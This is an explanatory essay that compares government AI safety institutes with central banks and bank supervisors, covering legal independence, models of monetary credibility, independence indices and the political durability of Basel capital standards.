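# AI Safety Institutes and Central Banks: Independence, Stable Mandates and Lasting International Commitments

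## What are AI safety institutes and bank supervisors, and why compare them?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. The first two, in the United Kingdom and the United States, date from November 2023. A bank supervisor is a public authority that checks whether banks are sound and follow the rules, and in many countries the central bank does this job. Both kinds of agency make agreements with their counterparts abroad, and these agreements have no legal force.

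Bank supervisors have cooperated in this way since the 1970s, and many countries that did not help write their standards have adopted them into national law. Legal independence is often credited for this, on the reasoning that a central bank that takes no orders from ministers can keep its promises to foreign colleagues when the government changes. Most AI safety institutes lack that protection because they are part of a ministry, and in 2025 ministers renamed and redirected both the British and the American one. The record so far does not clearly support the view that non-binding promises last because of independence, which would predict that the banking standards would hold and the institutes' promises would fail early. American politics changed parts of the banking standards even though the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is independent, and the institutes' international network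 continued after a sharp change in US policy.

### Central banks and bank supervision

A central bank issues a country's money and sets monetary policy, mainly by raising or lowering a short-term interest rate that other borrowing costs tend to follow. Higher rates discourage borrowing and spending, which restrains prices. The Federal Reserve's *Purposes & Functions* lists maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates as the three aims Congress has set for monetary policy in the United States.

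The Atlanta Fed's *Understanding the Fed* (2025) lists five functions: monetary policy, financial stability, the supervision and regulation of financial institutions, the payments system, and consumer protection together with community development. The St. Louis Fed's *Making Sense of the Federal Reserve* separates regulation, the written rules for financial institutions, from supervision, the enforcement of those rules. In the United States, the Board of Governors in Washington writes rules alongside other agencies, and the twelve regional Reserve Banks supervise. Many agencies do both jobs, so "bank supervision" in the wide sense covers both.

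An argument for keeping politicians away from interest rates does not automatically apply to bank supervision. The central bank announces a change in interest rates, and the change applies to the whole economy at once. A supervisory decision may concern a single bank, and the supervisor may keep it confidential. The affected bank also has lawyers and shareholders, and sometimes allies in the legislature.

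Many countries have their central bank supervise banks as well as set interest rates, partly because supervision tells it which banks are sound. A central bank lends to banks that run short of cash, and before lending it needs to know whether they are solvent, which is what bank examiners assess. Bank failures also sharply reduce lending, which can undo what the central bank is trying to achieve with interest rates. But a central bank responsible for the health of banks may be tempted to keep rates low to protect weak ones.

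In India, Brazil and Singapore, the central bank also supervises banks, while Japan, Canada and Germany have a separate supervisor.

### The Basel Committee and its standards

Bank supervisors from different countries meet mainly through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which agrees minimum standards for banks. The Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* page lists 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. In twelve of the 28, a central bank or monetary authority holds the only seat. Luxembourg's only seat belongs to its financial supervisor. The other fifteen have two or more seats, though not always for separate bodies, since the European Central Bank and its own supervisory arm hold one each. The United States has four seats, held by the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the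 Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

No finance ministry is a member of the Basel Committee. The Committee reports to a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision, and all ten chairs it lists for 1974 to 2024 came from central banks. Its secretariat is at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks. Yet the Committee's *Charter* does not require members to be independent of their governments. Members are central banks and bodies with direct authority over banks, and when admitting new ones, the Committee considers how much a country's banking sector matters to international financial stability.

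Much of the Committee's work concerns capital. A capital requirement is the least amount of loss-absorbing funding, chiefly shareholders' money and retained profits, that a bank must have in proportion to the risk of its assets. The rest of a bank's funding is debt, including customers' deposits. As the Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) explains the calculation, the bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight, adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and divides its capital by that total:

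capital ratio = regulatory capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* requires this ratio to be at least 8%. Within that minimum, the highest-quality capital (mostly common shares and retained earnings) must equal at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets.

Under the Committee's standard method for credit risk, a €100 loan to a company with no credit rating has a risk weight of 100%, so it counts as €100 of risk-weighted assets and needs €8 of capital. The bank can borrow the other €92. If the company repays only €95, the missing €5 comes out of the bank's capital and its depositors lose nothing. The same loan to a company with a top rating has a risk weight of 20%, so it counts as €20 and needs €1.60. A buffer of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, added to the minimum, raises the two capital requirements to €10.50 and €2.10.

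A country can therefore weaken the rule by lowering either the 8% ratio or the risk weights. Halving the risk weight on a class of loans cuts the capital required for those loans as much as halving the 8% would, but attracts less notice.

The Committee cannot compel anyone to apply these numbers. Under section 3 of its Charter, it has no "formal supranational authority" and its decisions "do not have legal force". It relies instead on its members' commitments in section 5 to implement the standards at home within the Committee's timetable, submit to reviews of how well they have done so, and promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests". The Committee decides by consensus, and the officials who attend should be senior enough to commit their institutions.

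A Basel standard is thus a non-binding standard, meaning a rule that states or agencies agree to follow but that creates no legal obligation between them. Under section 12 of its Charter, the Basel Committee expects each jurisdiction to write the standard into law through its own rule-making, as a minimum that it may exceed. The rule then binds that country's banks, but a government that wants to retreat can change it without withdrawing from a treaty or facing an international court. The government will still face scrutiny, because the Committee compares members' regulations with the agreed minimum and identifies material gaps.

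*Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the postcrisis international governance*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, notes that countries outside the Committee also widely adopt its standards, even though its Charter is not a treaty and it has no legal personality. That record makes the Committee an attractive model for newer fields.

### What an AI safety institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". Japan's followed in February 2024. IAPS finds that all three are technical bodies inside government, have a remit limited to the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy at large, and have no regulatory powers.

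AI safety institutes mainly evaluate AI models. Staff give a model tasks to learn what it can do, especially whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. IAPS groups three functions around this work: research on testing and safety, drafting standards and guidelines, and cooperating with companies and other governments. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, quotes the British institute's stated mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

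Without regulatory powers, an institute cannot order a company to hand over a model, hold back a release or pay a fine. It can make requests, test what the company agrees to show it, and report the results. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, which sets out the US institute's current tasks, therefore refers to "voluntary agreements" with developers. Unlike comparable bodies, the European Union's AI Office can demand information from developers and impose sanctions under the AI Act, which makes it closer to a bank supervisor than the first three institutes are.

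*From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reports a concern that institutes may grow too close to the companies whose models they need to see, because they depend on those companies' goodwill. An agency can be independent of industry without being independent of ministers, or the reverse, and the comparison with central banks is about independence from ministers.

On that second count, the first institutes began with little. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), places the British institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the American one in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, and the Japanese one in the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency. Their funding differed more than their legal position.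 The UK institute started with £100 million and a promise of funding to 2030. The US institute had $10 million for 2024/25, and Congress decides its funding each year.

The British and American bodies have since changed their names, in the American case twice.

| Country | Name | Period | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Frontier AI taskforce (forerunner) | April to November 2023 | DSIT |
| UK | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to February 2025 | DSIT |
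| UK | AI Security Institute | Since February 2025 | DSIT |
| US | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to June 2025 | NIST, Department of Commerce |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | NIST, Department of Commerce |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Since autumn 2026 | NIST, Department of Commerce |

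On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The latest American name appeared after that and was in use by 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The last column gives the formal host. By November 2026, officials at the US center had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

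### How far the comparison goes

AI safety institutes and bank supervisors make international commitments in a similar way. Specialists in one government deal directly with their counterparts in another, and they agree on common methods without a treaty. The British and American institutes jointly tested a model before its release while both still had "safety" in their names, and NIST's news list includes a later joint exercise under their new names, the AI Security Institute and CAISI. The wider network of institutes has published shared practices for measuring what AI systems can do.

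The obvious difference is legal protection. A central bank typically has a statute that gives its head a fixed term, limits the grounds for dismissal and secures its budget. The head of a ministry unit normally has none of these protections. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, was able to turn the AI Safety Institute into CAISI just by announcing it, and NIST (2025) presented the change to its advisers as one of several items of agency news.

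A second, less discussed difference is that most Basel members can carry out what they agree to, because they write or enforce the rules for banks in their own country. An AI safety institute can make commitments only about its own conduct. It can share a testing method or lend staff to a joint exercise, but it cannot promise that any company will do anything. Its commitments are therefore easier to keep. A bank that must raise more capital has a reason to lobby against a Basel standard, but hardly anyone has a comparable reason to lobby against a common way of reporting test results. If the institutes' network survives a change of government, that may show only that its members had to do little. The network also dates only from November 2024, whereas the Basel Committee has lasted through half a century of elections.

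Three things can last or fail to last: an institution, its mandate and its international commitments. An institution survives if it still exists as an organisation, with staff and a budget, whatever its name. Its mandate is the set of tasks and aims that a law, an order or a minister gives it. Its international commitments are what it has promised its peers abroad. Different people control each of these. Abolishing an agency that has a statute takes an act of the legislature, while a minister can often rewrite the tasks of a departmental unit quickly. Dropping an international commitment may take no formal decision, since officials can stop taking part.

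So the three can change at different times. In June 2025 the US institute was given a new name and a new list of tasks, but it stayed inside the same host and its government stayed in the network. Conversely, a bank supervisor can keep its statute, leadership and mandate but adopt a weaker version of a standard that it helped to write. Legal independence would then have protected the institution but not the commitment.

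## How is a central bank made independent, and how is that measured?

The economic argument for central bank independence begins with a government's incentive to break a promise of low inflation once people have acted on it. People who foresee this do not believe the promise. One remedy is to give control of monetary policy to someone with less reason to break the promise. Walsh (2005), in *Central bank independence*, uses "independence" to mean freedom from direct political influence over monetary policy. Lawmakers create that freedom through a handful of legal provisions, and since the 1980s economists have scored those provisions and compared the scores with inflation.

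### Why a promise of low inflation is hard to keep

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, described the general problem, which economists call time inconsistency. The plan that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best after people have responded to it. In one of their examples, the best outcome is that nobody builds on a flood plain, so the government announces that it will not pay for dams there. But if houses go up anyway, protecting them becomes the sensible policy. Builders know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. A law against building on the plain would prevent the waste. The government makes the best available choice at each stage but still ends up worse off than if it had given up the choice.

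Barro and Gordon developed the same argument for inflation in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983). In the usual account, workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people and output rises. A central bank can therefore raise output by causing more inflation than people expect, but this stops working once they anticipate it.

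Barro and Gordon wrote their model in terms of unemployment. A simple version in terms of output, close to the one that Midthjell (2016), in *Monetary Policy*, teaches at the University of Oslo, has two equations:

loss = ½π² + ½λ(y − yₙ − k)²

y = yₙ + π − πᵉ

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected, both in per cent. Output is y, and yₙ is its normal level, where it settles when inflation is what people expected. The policymaker wants output to be k per cent above normal, perhaps because taxes discourage work or because an election is near. The weight λ (lambda) measures how much the policymaker cares about output compared with inflation.

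The central bank chooses π after workers and firms have fixed wages, so it takes πᵉ as given. Substituting the second equation into the first and minimising the loss gives the bank's best choice:

π = λ(πᵉ + k) ÷ (1 + λ)

Suppose k = 4 and λ = 0.5. If people expect no inflation, the bank's best choice is 1.33% inflation, which raises output 1.33% above normal. If people then come to expect 1.33%, the bank's best choice rises to 1.78%. Expected and actual inflation keep rising until they match at π = λk, or 2%, where output is back at its normal level.

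| Situation | Inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe a promise of zero inflation and the bank breaks it | 1.33% | 1.33% | 2.67 |
| The bank promises zero inflation and cannot break the promise | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| The bank is free to choose and people foresee its choice | 2% | 0% | 6 |

Once people believe a bank's promise, breaking it (a loss of 2.67) always looks better than keeping it (a loss of 4). People understand this, so they do not believe a bank that is free to choose, and the loss is 6.

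These models support a rule that the policymaker cannot change, but they do not by themselves call for an independent central bank. Debelle and Fischer point out in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* that a purely technical institute could apply such a rule. The case for an independent institution that can use some judgement came later.

### The conservative central banker

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the example above, a banker with λ = 0.1 produces inflation of 0.4%, while one who shares society's λ of 0.5 produces 2%. Average output is the same under both. Appointing the first banker reduces society's loss, still calculated with λ = 0.5, from 6 to 4.08, close to the loss of 4 under an unbreakable promise.

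The cost appears when something hits the economy after workers and firms have fixed wages. A jump in the price of oil, for example, adds a shock ε to the second equation:

y = yₙ + π − πᵉ + ε

The bank can soften the fall in output by allowing more inflation. Under its best response, output still falls by a share 1 ÷ (1 + λ) of the shock, which is 67% for a banker with λ = 0.5 and 91% for a conservative banker with λ = 0.1. If the shock would otherwise cut output by 3%, the first banker lets output fall by 2% and inflation rise from 2% to 3%. The conservative banker lets output fall by 2.7% and inflation rise only from 0.4% to about 0.7%.

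Whether society gains overall depends on how large the shocks are. With these numbers, the conservative banker does better on average unless the standard deviation of the shocks exceeds about 6.6% of output, a level that would make the economy extremely unstable. A banker who ignored output (λ = 0) would do worse than the one with λ = 0.1 once the standard deviation passed about 1.4%. Rogoff shows more generally that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

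Debelle and Fischer looked for evidence of the harm from rigidity in the record of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, which had a strong reputation for fighting inflation. In the disinflation of the early 1980s, Germany lost output worth 21.2% of GDP while inflation fell by just under six percentage points. The United States lost 16.2% while inflation fell by almost nine points. Germany thus lost about twice as much output, relative to GDP, for each point of lower inflation. This is hard to explain if independence makes a bank more credible, because people who expect inflation to fall should moderate their wage demands, which should reduce the loss of output. Debelle and Fischer also found that, across industrial countries, output losses in recessions were larger where the central bank was more independent. They concluded that a central bank can be too independent.

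Later theory offered a way to get low inflation without the rigidity. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes that the government set the bank's target below the inflation rate society wants, by the amount the bank is expected to overshoot. In the example, a banker with society's λ and a target of −2% would produce zero inflation on average and still respond to shocks as society would wish. This works only if output does not depend on past output and the government does not later change the target.

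Setting the target and setting interest rates are separate powers. Debelle and Fischer call freedom to choose the aims of policy "goal independence" and freedom to choose the means "instrument independence". The Bank of England has only instrument independence, since the government sets its inflation target. The European Central Bank (ECB) must pursue price stability but sets the numerical definition itself. Walsh rates the Federal Reserve's goal independence as high, because Congress described its aims so vaguely that the Fed has to turn them into specific goals itself. An elected government can therefore control a central bank's mandate without directing its day-to-day decisions.

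### The legal devices

A government can influence a central banker by offering another term, threatening dismissal, giving orders, cutting the budget or demanding loans. Each of the main legal safeguards blocks one of these methods.

Long terms make central bankers less dependent on the current government and give them a reason to protect their reputations. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, found that reputation can partly replace a formal rule, but less so when the policymaker cares little about the future, as someone about to leave office might. The seven members of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors have fourteen-year terms, and one term ends every two years. A president who serves four years can count on filling only two seats, although early resignations often open more. The chair's term in that role is only four years.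 The six members of the ECB's Executive Board serve a single eight-year term, so they have no reappointment to seek. The Governor of the Bank of England also serves a single eight-year term, while outside members of its interest-rate committee have renewable three-year terms.

A long term protects a central banker only if ministers cannot end it at will. Under the Federal Reserve Act, the president may remove a governor only "for cause". Courts had to consider what that phrase means after President Trump tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook in August 2025. In the euro area, only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a member of the ECB's Executive Board, and only at the ECB's request, for serious misconduct or because the member no longer meets the conditions for the job. The Bank of England's board can remove the Governor, with the Chancellor's consent, on grounds such as unfitness, bankruptcy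 or long absence.

The ECB has the clearest ban on instructions. The EU treaty forbids it to take orders from governments or EU institutions, and governments agree not to try to influence it. American law has no equally broad ban, so the Fed's independence depends more on its governors' terms of office and the rules for dismissing them. The Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury give the Bank orders on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, subject to Parliament's approval. Such a power can be compatible with the purpose of independence. Debelle and Fischer cite a model by the economist Susanne Lohmann in which the government can overrule a conservative central banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. The threat of being overruled makes the banker respond more strongly to large shocks, and the government never has to carry it out.

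Controlling its own funding protects a central bank from budget cuts meant as punishment. The Fed pays its costs from its own income, mainly interest on the securities it holds, and Congress does not vote on its spending. The ECB's finances are separate from the EU budget, and national central banks supply its capital. The Bank of England funds its policy work partly through a levy on banks.

Limits on lending matter because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with newly created money. The EU treaty forbids central banks from giving governments overdrafts or buying debt directly from them. The Fed, too, may buy government debt only in the open market. British law is looser, and the government has an overdraft at the Bank of England, the Ways and Means facility.

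These protections also vary in how hard they are to repeal. Congress or Parliament can change its central bank's law by passing another act, while every EU member state must agree to change the ECB's treaty protections.

### Turning laws into a score

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) introduced what became the most widely used index of legal independence. The index scores the central bank laws of up to 72 countries on sixteen features, each from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent), separately for four periods between 1950 and 1989. The overall score is a weighted average of the feature scores.

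| Group | Features | Weight | Provisions that score 1 | Provisions that score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the bank | 4 | 0.20 | Term over eight years; the bank's own board appoints; no provision for dismissal; no other government office | Term under four years; one or two ministers appoint; the executive can dismiss unconditionally; no rule against other offices |
| Policy formulation | 3 | 0.15 | The bank alone makes monetary policy, has the last word on its legal aims and takes part in the budget process | The bank has no say and the executive always prevails |
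| Objectives | 1 | 0.15 | Price stability is the main or only aim and the bank prevails in a conflict | Price stability is not among the stated aims |
| Lending to government | 8 | 0.50 | The law prohibits lending, or the bank controls its terms | The law sets no limits, or the executive alone decides the terms |

A governor's five-year term scores 0.5, and appointment by the finance minister scores 0. A rule that the minister can dismiss the governor only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.83, and a ban on the governor holding any other government post scores 1. The four scores average 0.58, and multiplying that by the weight of 0.20 adds about 0.12 to the bank's total. If the legislature then let the minister dismiss the governor at will, the total would fall by only 0.04. Lending rules carry ten times the weight of the dismissal rule. That suits an index designed to explain inflation,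 but the total can mislead as a guide to how easily a government could take over the bank.

In the 1980s West Germany had the highest score, 0.69, followed by Switzerland and Austria. The United States scored 0.48, the United Kingdom 0.27 and Japan 0.18. The median was 0.33 in industrial countries and 0.34 in developing countries, although inflation was far higher in many developing countries.

Newer datasets cover more countries and years. Garriga (2025), in *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World*, codes the same four groups of provisions for 192 countries from 1970 to 2023 and records whether each reform raised or lowered independence. Romelli (2025), in *Trends in central bank independence*, covers 155 countries over the century to 2023. Legal independence rose in both rich and poor countries, and continued to rise after the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic.

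Governments pass central bank independence laws for various reasons. In *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, Romelli (2022) found that countries tend to converge on their region's level of independence, and lists loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) among the pressures for reform. A government that changes its law to satisfy a lender or match its neighbours may have little intention of letting the bank act independently.

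### When practice departs from the law

Argentina had a legal independence score of 0.40 in the 1980s, well above the median, and its central bank governors had a legal term of four years. By custom, however, the governor offered to resign whenever there was a new government, or even just a new finance minister. Between 1950 and 1989 the average governor lasted about thirteen months.

To capture this, Cukierman and colleagues used the turnover rate:

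turnover rate = number of changes of the institution's head ÷ number of years observed

Argentina replaced its central bank governor an average of 0.93 times a year. No industrial country had a turnover rate above 0.20, or one change every five years, but more than half of the developing countries did. Cukierman and colleagues put the threshold above which turnover threatens independence at about 0.20 to 0.25, because most electoral cycles last at least four years. Above that level, governors typically leave before the government that appointed them does, and cannot plan beyond the next election.

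The length of a governor's legal term explained very little of the difference in turnover between countries. Turnover was also almost unrelated to the legal index as a whole, so a country's statute is a poor predictor of how often the country replaces its governor.

Low turnover of central bank governors is weaker evidence of independence than high turnover is of dependence, because an obedient governor can stay in office for decades. Cukierman and colleagues suspected this had happened in Iceland, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom. The turnover rate also does not distinguish retirements from forced resignations.

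A central bank can also be more independent in practice than in law. Cukierman and colleagues sent specialists a questionnaire about what happened in their countries, including who won disputes and how tightly the bank limited its lending. Italy ranked fifth of 23 countries on the questionnaire, although its law ranked fifteenth of the 21 industrial countries. Statutes leave many situations open, and custom, personalities and the quality of a bank's research staff help determine what happens then.

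### Does independence lower inflation?

Industrial countries whose central banks have more legal independence tend to have lower inflation. Using data from the 1970s, Walsh estimates that moving from the Bank of England's status before its 1997 reform to that of the Bundesbank would be associated with inflation roughly four percentage points lower. Early studies also found no link between independence and a less stable economy, which led some economists to call independence a "free lunch". The German output losses that Debelle and Fischer reported are evidence against that description.

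Among developing countries, Cukierman and colleagues found no link between the legal index and inflation, even where governors changed rarely. They did find a strong link between inflation and the turnover rate of governors. One more change of governor every four years was associated with money losing about seven percentage points more of its value each year.

The result for industrial countries also depends heavily on one part of the law, the limits on lending to government. When Cukierman and colleagues separated the components, these limits accounted for the link with inflation, and the rules on the governor's appointment and dismissal, on policy formulation and on objectives made no significant contribution. This does not prove that secure tenure is useless, because many of these provisions occur together, which makes their separate effects hard to detect. But the provisions that other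 kinds of agency could copy most easily, such as fixed terms, have the weakest statistical support. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* points out that the Fed already cannot finance the government directly, so evidence about lending limits is little help to Congress in deciding what else to change.

Adam Posen argued in 1993, in Walsh's summary, that strong political groups opposed to inflation produce both low inflation and independent central banks. On this view, a new statute will not lower inflation where such groups are missing. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little about inflation once they accounted for other differences between countries. Japan fits Posen's view. Its central bank had little legal independence and the Ministry of Finance strongly influenced it, but inflation was low because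 the ministry itself was unusually hostile to inflation.

Inflation may also cause turnover, since governments dismiss governors who fail to control prices. Cukierman and colleagues tested this by comparing successive periods of about ten years. High turnover in one period predicted higher inflation in the next, and high inflation predicted higher turnover. They concluded that the two reinforce each other. The test makes it less likely that turnover is only a result of inflation, but it cannot rule out a third factor, such as chronic political instability, that causes both.

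Taken together, the studies indicate that legal independence probably helps a government keep a promise of low inflation where officials generally obey the law and influential groups want the promise kept. They provide much weaker evidence that a statute can create those conditions.

### Why bank supervisors have less protection

Almost all of this research concerns monetary policy. None of the sixteen features in the Cukierman index measures independence in bank supervision. A central bank whose law names price stability as its only aim scores 0.8 for objectives, but only 0.6 if the law also names a stable banking system.

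The problem of broken promises arises in supervision. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep banks sound, as one of its three main examples, with monetary and tax policy. The logic resembles that of the flood plain. A government wants banks to believe that it will not rescue them, so that they take fewer risks. But when a large bank is about to fail, a rescue may cost less than letting it collapse, so bankers who expect a rescue take the risks anyway.

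Supervisory independence means freedom from political direction in writing and enforcing bank rules. In a 2002 IMF working paper, Marc Quintyn and Michael Taylor divided it into four dimensions. A supervisor needs freedom to write the technical rules and to apply them to individual banks, from granting a licence to closing a failing bank. It also needs to be institutionally separate from the executive, with secure terms for its leaders, and to control its own budget and staffing. A supervisor may have only some of these. Many can inspect banks without interference but must leave the rules to a ministry or parliament.

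The United States and the euro area both protect the independence of bank supervision less than that of monetary policy. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is a bureau of the US Treasury. The Comptroller has a five-year term, but by statute the president can remove the Comptroller after giving the Senate reasons, whereas a Fed governor can be removed only for "cause". The Comptroller has some protection because bank fees fund the office and the law forbids the Treasury Secretary to block its rules. In the euro area, the treaty protects the ECB's independence in monetary policy, but the ECB's detailed supervisory powers come from a 2013 EU regulation, which governments can amend without changing the treaty. EU legislators also write the main capital rules that the ECB enforces.

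Politicians have reasons to keep this control. Closing a bank costs its shareholders, and possibly taxpayers, money, and ministers expect to answer for the result. Supervisors also use coercive powers against particular firms, which makes courts and legislatures reluctant to leave those powers unchecked. Success is also harder to measure than in monetary policy, because supervision has no single published figure comparable to the inflation rate.

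In Core Principle 2 of its Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision, the Basel Committee nevertheless calls for supervisors in every country to have operational independence, accountability, adequate resources and legal protection. Under the detailed criteria, neither government nor industry should interfere in a way that compromises that independence. The head of the agency should have a minimum term, and the government should remove the head only for reasons set out in law and publish those reasons.

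The IMF and the World Bank assess countries against the Core Principles on a scale from compliant to non-compliant. IMF reviews of these assessments have repeatedly found independence and resources among the weaker areas. Typical problems include ministry representatives on the supervisor's board, ministers who decide on licences or hear appeals against the supervisor's decisions, and laws that let a government dismiss the head without publishing its reasons. A country can therefore score highly for central bank independence while its bank supervisor still needs a minister's approval to withdraw a bank's licence.

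## Has independence protected international banking standards from changes of government?

Independence is said to protect Basel standards because central bankers and supervisors with secure jobs meet for years to agree a standard, then write it into national rules under powers they already hold. Quaglia (2019), in *The politics of state compliance with international “soft law” in finance*, notes that these officials, unlike trade negotiators, generally have no specific mandate from politicians, and that no parliament formally ratifies what they agree. A newly elected parliament therefore has no earlier ratification vote to reverse.

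An election can still interfere at every step.

| Step | How independence should help | How an election can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Officials negotiate for years | Long terms keep the same people in the talks | The new government fills posts as terms end or officials resign |
| They agree a standard | Ministers cannot give them orders | Legislators demand a say in the country's position |
| They write it into national rules | They already have the power, so parliament need not vote | Legislators hold that power themselves, or press regulators to delay and amend |
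| They keep the rules in force | They need not fear dismissal for enforcing them | New officials rewrite the rules, or the legislature overrides them |

Negotiations over international banking standards have been well protected from changes of government. Talks on Basel II, the second capital accord, gained momentum in June 1999 under a Democratic president and ended in June 2004 under a Republican one. The Federal Reserve was their main sponsor throughout. Congress did not hold a hearing on the talks until February 2003. That November, a House committee wrote to regulators asking that Congress review Basel II before any final agreement, but the law did not require Congress's approval and the regulators went ahead without it.

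The later steps are more exposed to changes of government. In the EU, the main capital rules are legislation, so politicians have a formal role in making them. In the United States, an agency that can adopt a standard without a vote in Congress can also drop it that way.

### Why regulators might keep their promises

Anne-Marie Slaughter gave an optimistic account in *A New World Order* (2004), arguing that regulators, judges and legislators now deal directly with their counterparts abroad instead of leaving foreign relations to diplomats. Regulators who meet repeatedly exchange information, learn whom they can trust and come to care about their standing among their peers. This gives them a reason to keep promises that no court would enforce, and an election at home does not remove that reason.

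Pierre-Hugues Verdier was more doubtful in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), because regulators remain answerable to politicians and interest groups at home. A network works well when every member gains from having the same rule. When a rule costs one country's banks more than another's, as capital standards often do, the network cannot compensate the losers and has few ways to punish a member that backs out.

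Ethan Kapstein gives more weight to power in explaining the 1988 Accord, the first Basel capital standard. In 1983, after debt crises in developing countries, Congress told US regulators to strengthen bank capital and to encourage other countries to do the same. In 1987 the United States and the United Kingdom agreed common capital rules. Banks from other countries, above all Japan, then risked worse access to New York and London if their governments stayed out. The Basel Committee reached a wider agreement within eighteen months. Beth Simmons argued in 2001 that the dominant financial centre usually moves first, and that others follow on capital rules because investors and trading partners avoid banks that look weak. If Kapstein and Simmons are right, a standard lasts as long as the largest financial powers want it, and the legal protection of officials elsewhere matters much less.

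David Singer argued that regulators face pressure from both legislators and banks. If a regulator raises capital requirements when other countries do not, domestic banks become less competitive and complain to legislators. If the regulator does nothing, it risks a banking crisis, for which legislators will also blame it. An international standard lets the regulator raise requirements without putting domestic banks at a disadvantage, because foreign rivals must raise capital too. The threat of political interference is therefore part of why regulators seek a standard, and a regulator fully insulated from politics would have less need for one.

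Quaglia builds on Singer's account to explain why the United States and the EU failed to apply standards they had helped to write. Large international banks have the staff and contacts to influence talks in Basel. Small domestic banks have little influence there, but they have good access to their own legislators, so they fight the standard when it has to be adopted at home.

| | Basel II (2004) | Basel III (2010) |
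|---|---|---|
| United States | Not in effect before the 2008 crisis | Complied |
| European Union | Complied | Did not comply with core parts |

US regulators planned to apply Basel II to about a dozen large banks and leave some 7,000 others under the 1988 rules. An official study in 2005 estimated that capital requirements would fall by about 15% on average at the large banks, and by more than 26% at half of them. Small banks objected that this would give their largest competitors an advantage. Most members of the House of Representatives have small banks in their districts, while the large banks are concentrated in a few states. Members of both parties sponsored a bill to require a review of Basel II. The bill failed, but the regulators limited how far capital could fall and issued final rules only in December 2007, after the agreed deadline. In this case, resistance to the international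 standard kept capital requirements higher than they would have been under it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had warned that Basel II threatened financial stability.

In the EU, where Basel II applied to all banks, a study for the European Commission estimated that its effect on capital would range from a 3% fall to a 2% rise. Small banks had little reason to oppose it, and the EU passed its law in June 2006. Basel III divided European banks much more. The Committee rejected continental banks' requests for lower risk weights on loans to small and medium-sized firms and for permission to keep counting "hybrids", which mix features of debt and shares, as high-quality capital.

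EU legislators then granted the first request in EU law. Their 2013 law multiplied the risk-weighted value of qualifying loans to smaller firms by 0.7619. For a €100 loan with a 100% risk weight, this cut the capital required from €10.50 to €8, the amount banks had needed before Basel III added its buffer.

Party politics explains little of this resistance. The American bill had sponsors from both parties. In May 2010, Germany's government and opposition parties jointly opposed a major tightening of capital rules. An unpopular distribution of costs was a greater threat to regulators than a change of governing party.

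### What studies of adoption have found

*Compliance with International Soft Law* (Ho, 2002) examined which of 107 countries implemented the 1988 Accord. Democracies were consistently more likely to do so. Market forces explained part of the pattern, which is consistent with countries adopting the rules for the sake of their reputation. There was some evidence that corruption and divided government reduced adoption, and countries that had been through a banking crisis were less likely to adopt. A later article with the same main title used a neural network instead of traditional statistical methods and also found that democracies were more likely to implement the Accord.

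Ho's result is evidence against elections being the main danger to Basel standards, since democracies would then have had the worse record. But it covers only adoption, and a country may readily adopt a rule and later abandon it. The effect of democracy may also differ between kinds of rule. Amano studied macroprudential rules, which restrict credit to make a financial crisis less likely, and argues that democracies adopt fewer of them because voters feel the restrictions immediately but can hardly tell afterwards whether they prevented a crisis.

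Jones and Zeitz (2019), in *Regulatory convergence in the financial periphery*, found that regulators outside the Committee tended to follow regulators to whom they had links through banks, investors or professional contacts. They studied countries with no seat on the Committee and no deep financial system of their own, using data on Basel II adoption in more than ninety jurisdictions. They used spatial lag models, a type of regression in which one country's decision can depend on earlier decisions in the countries connected to it.

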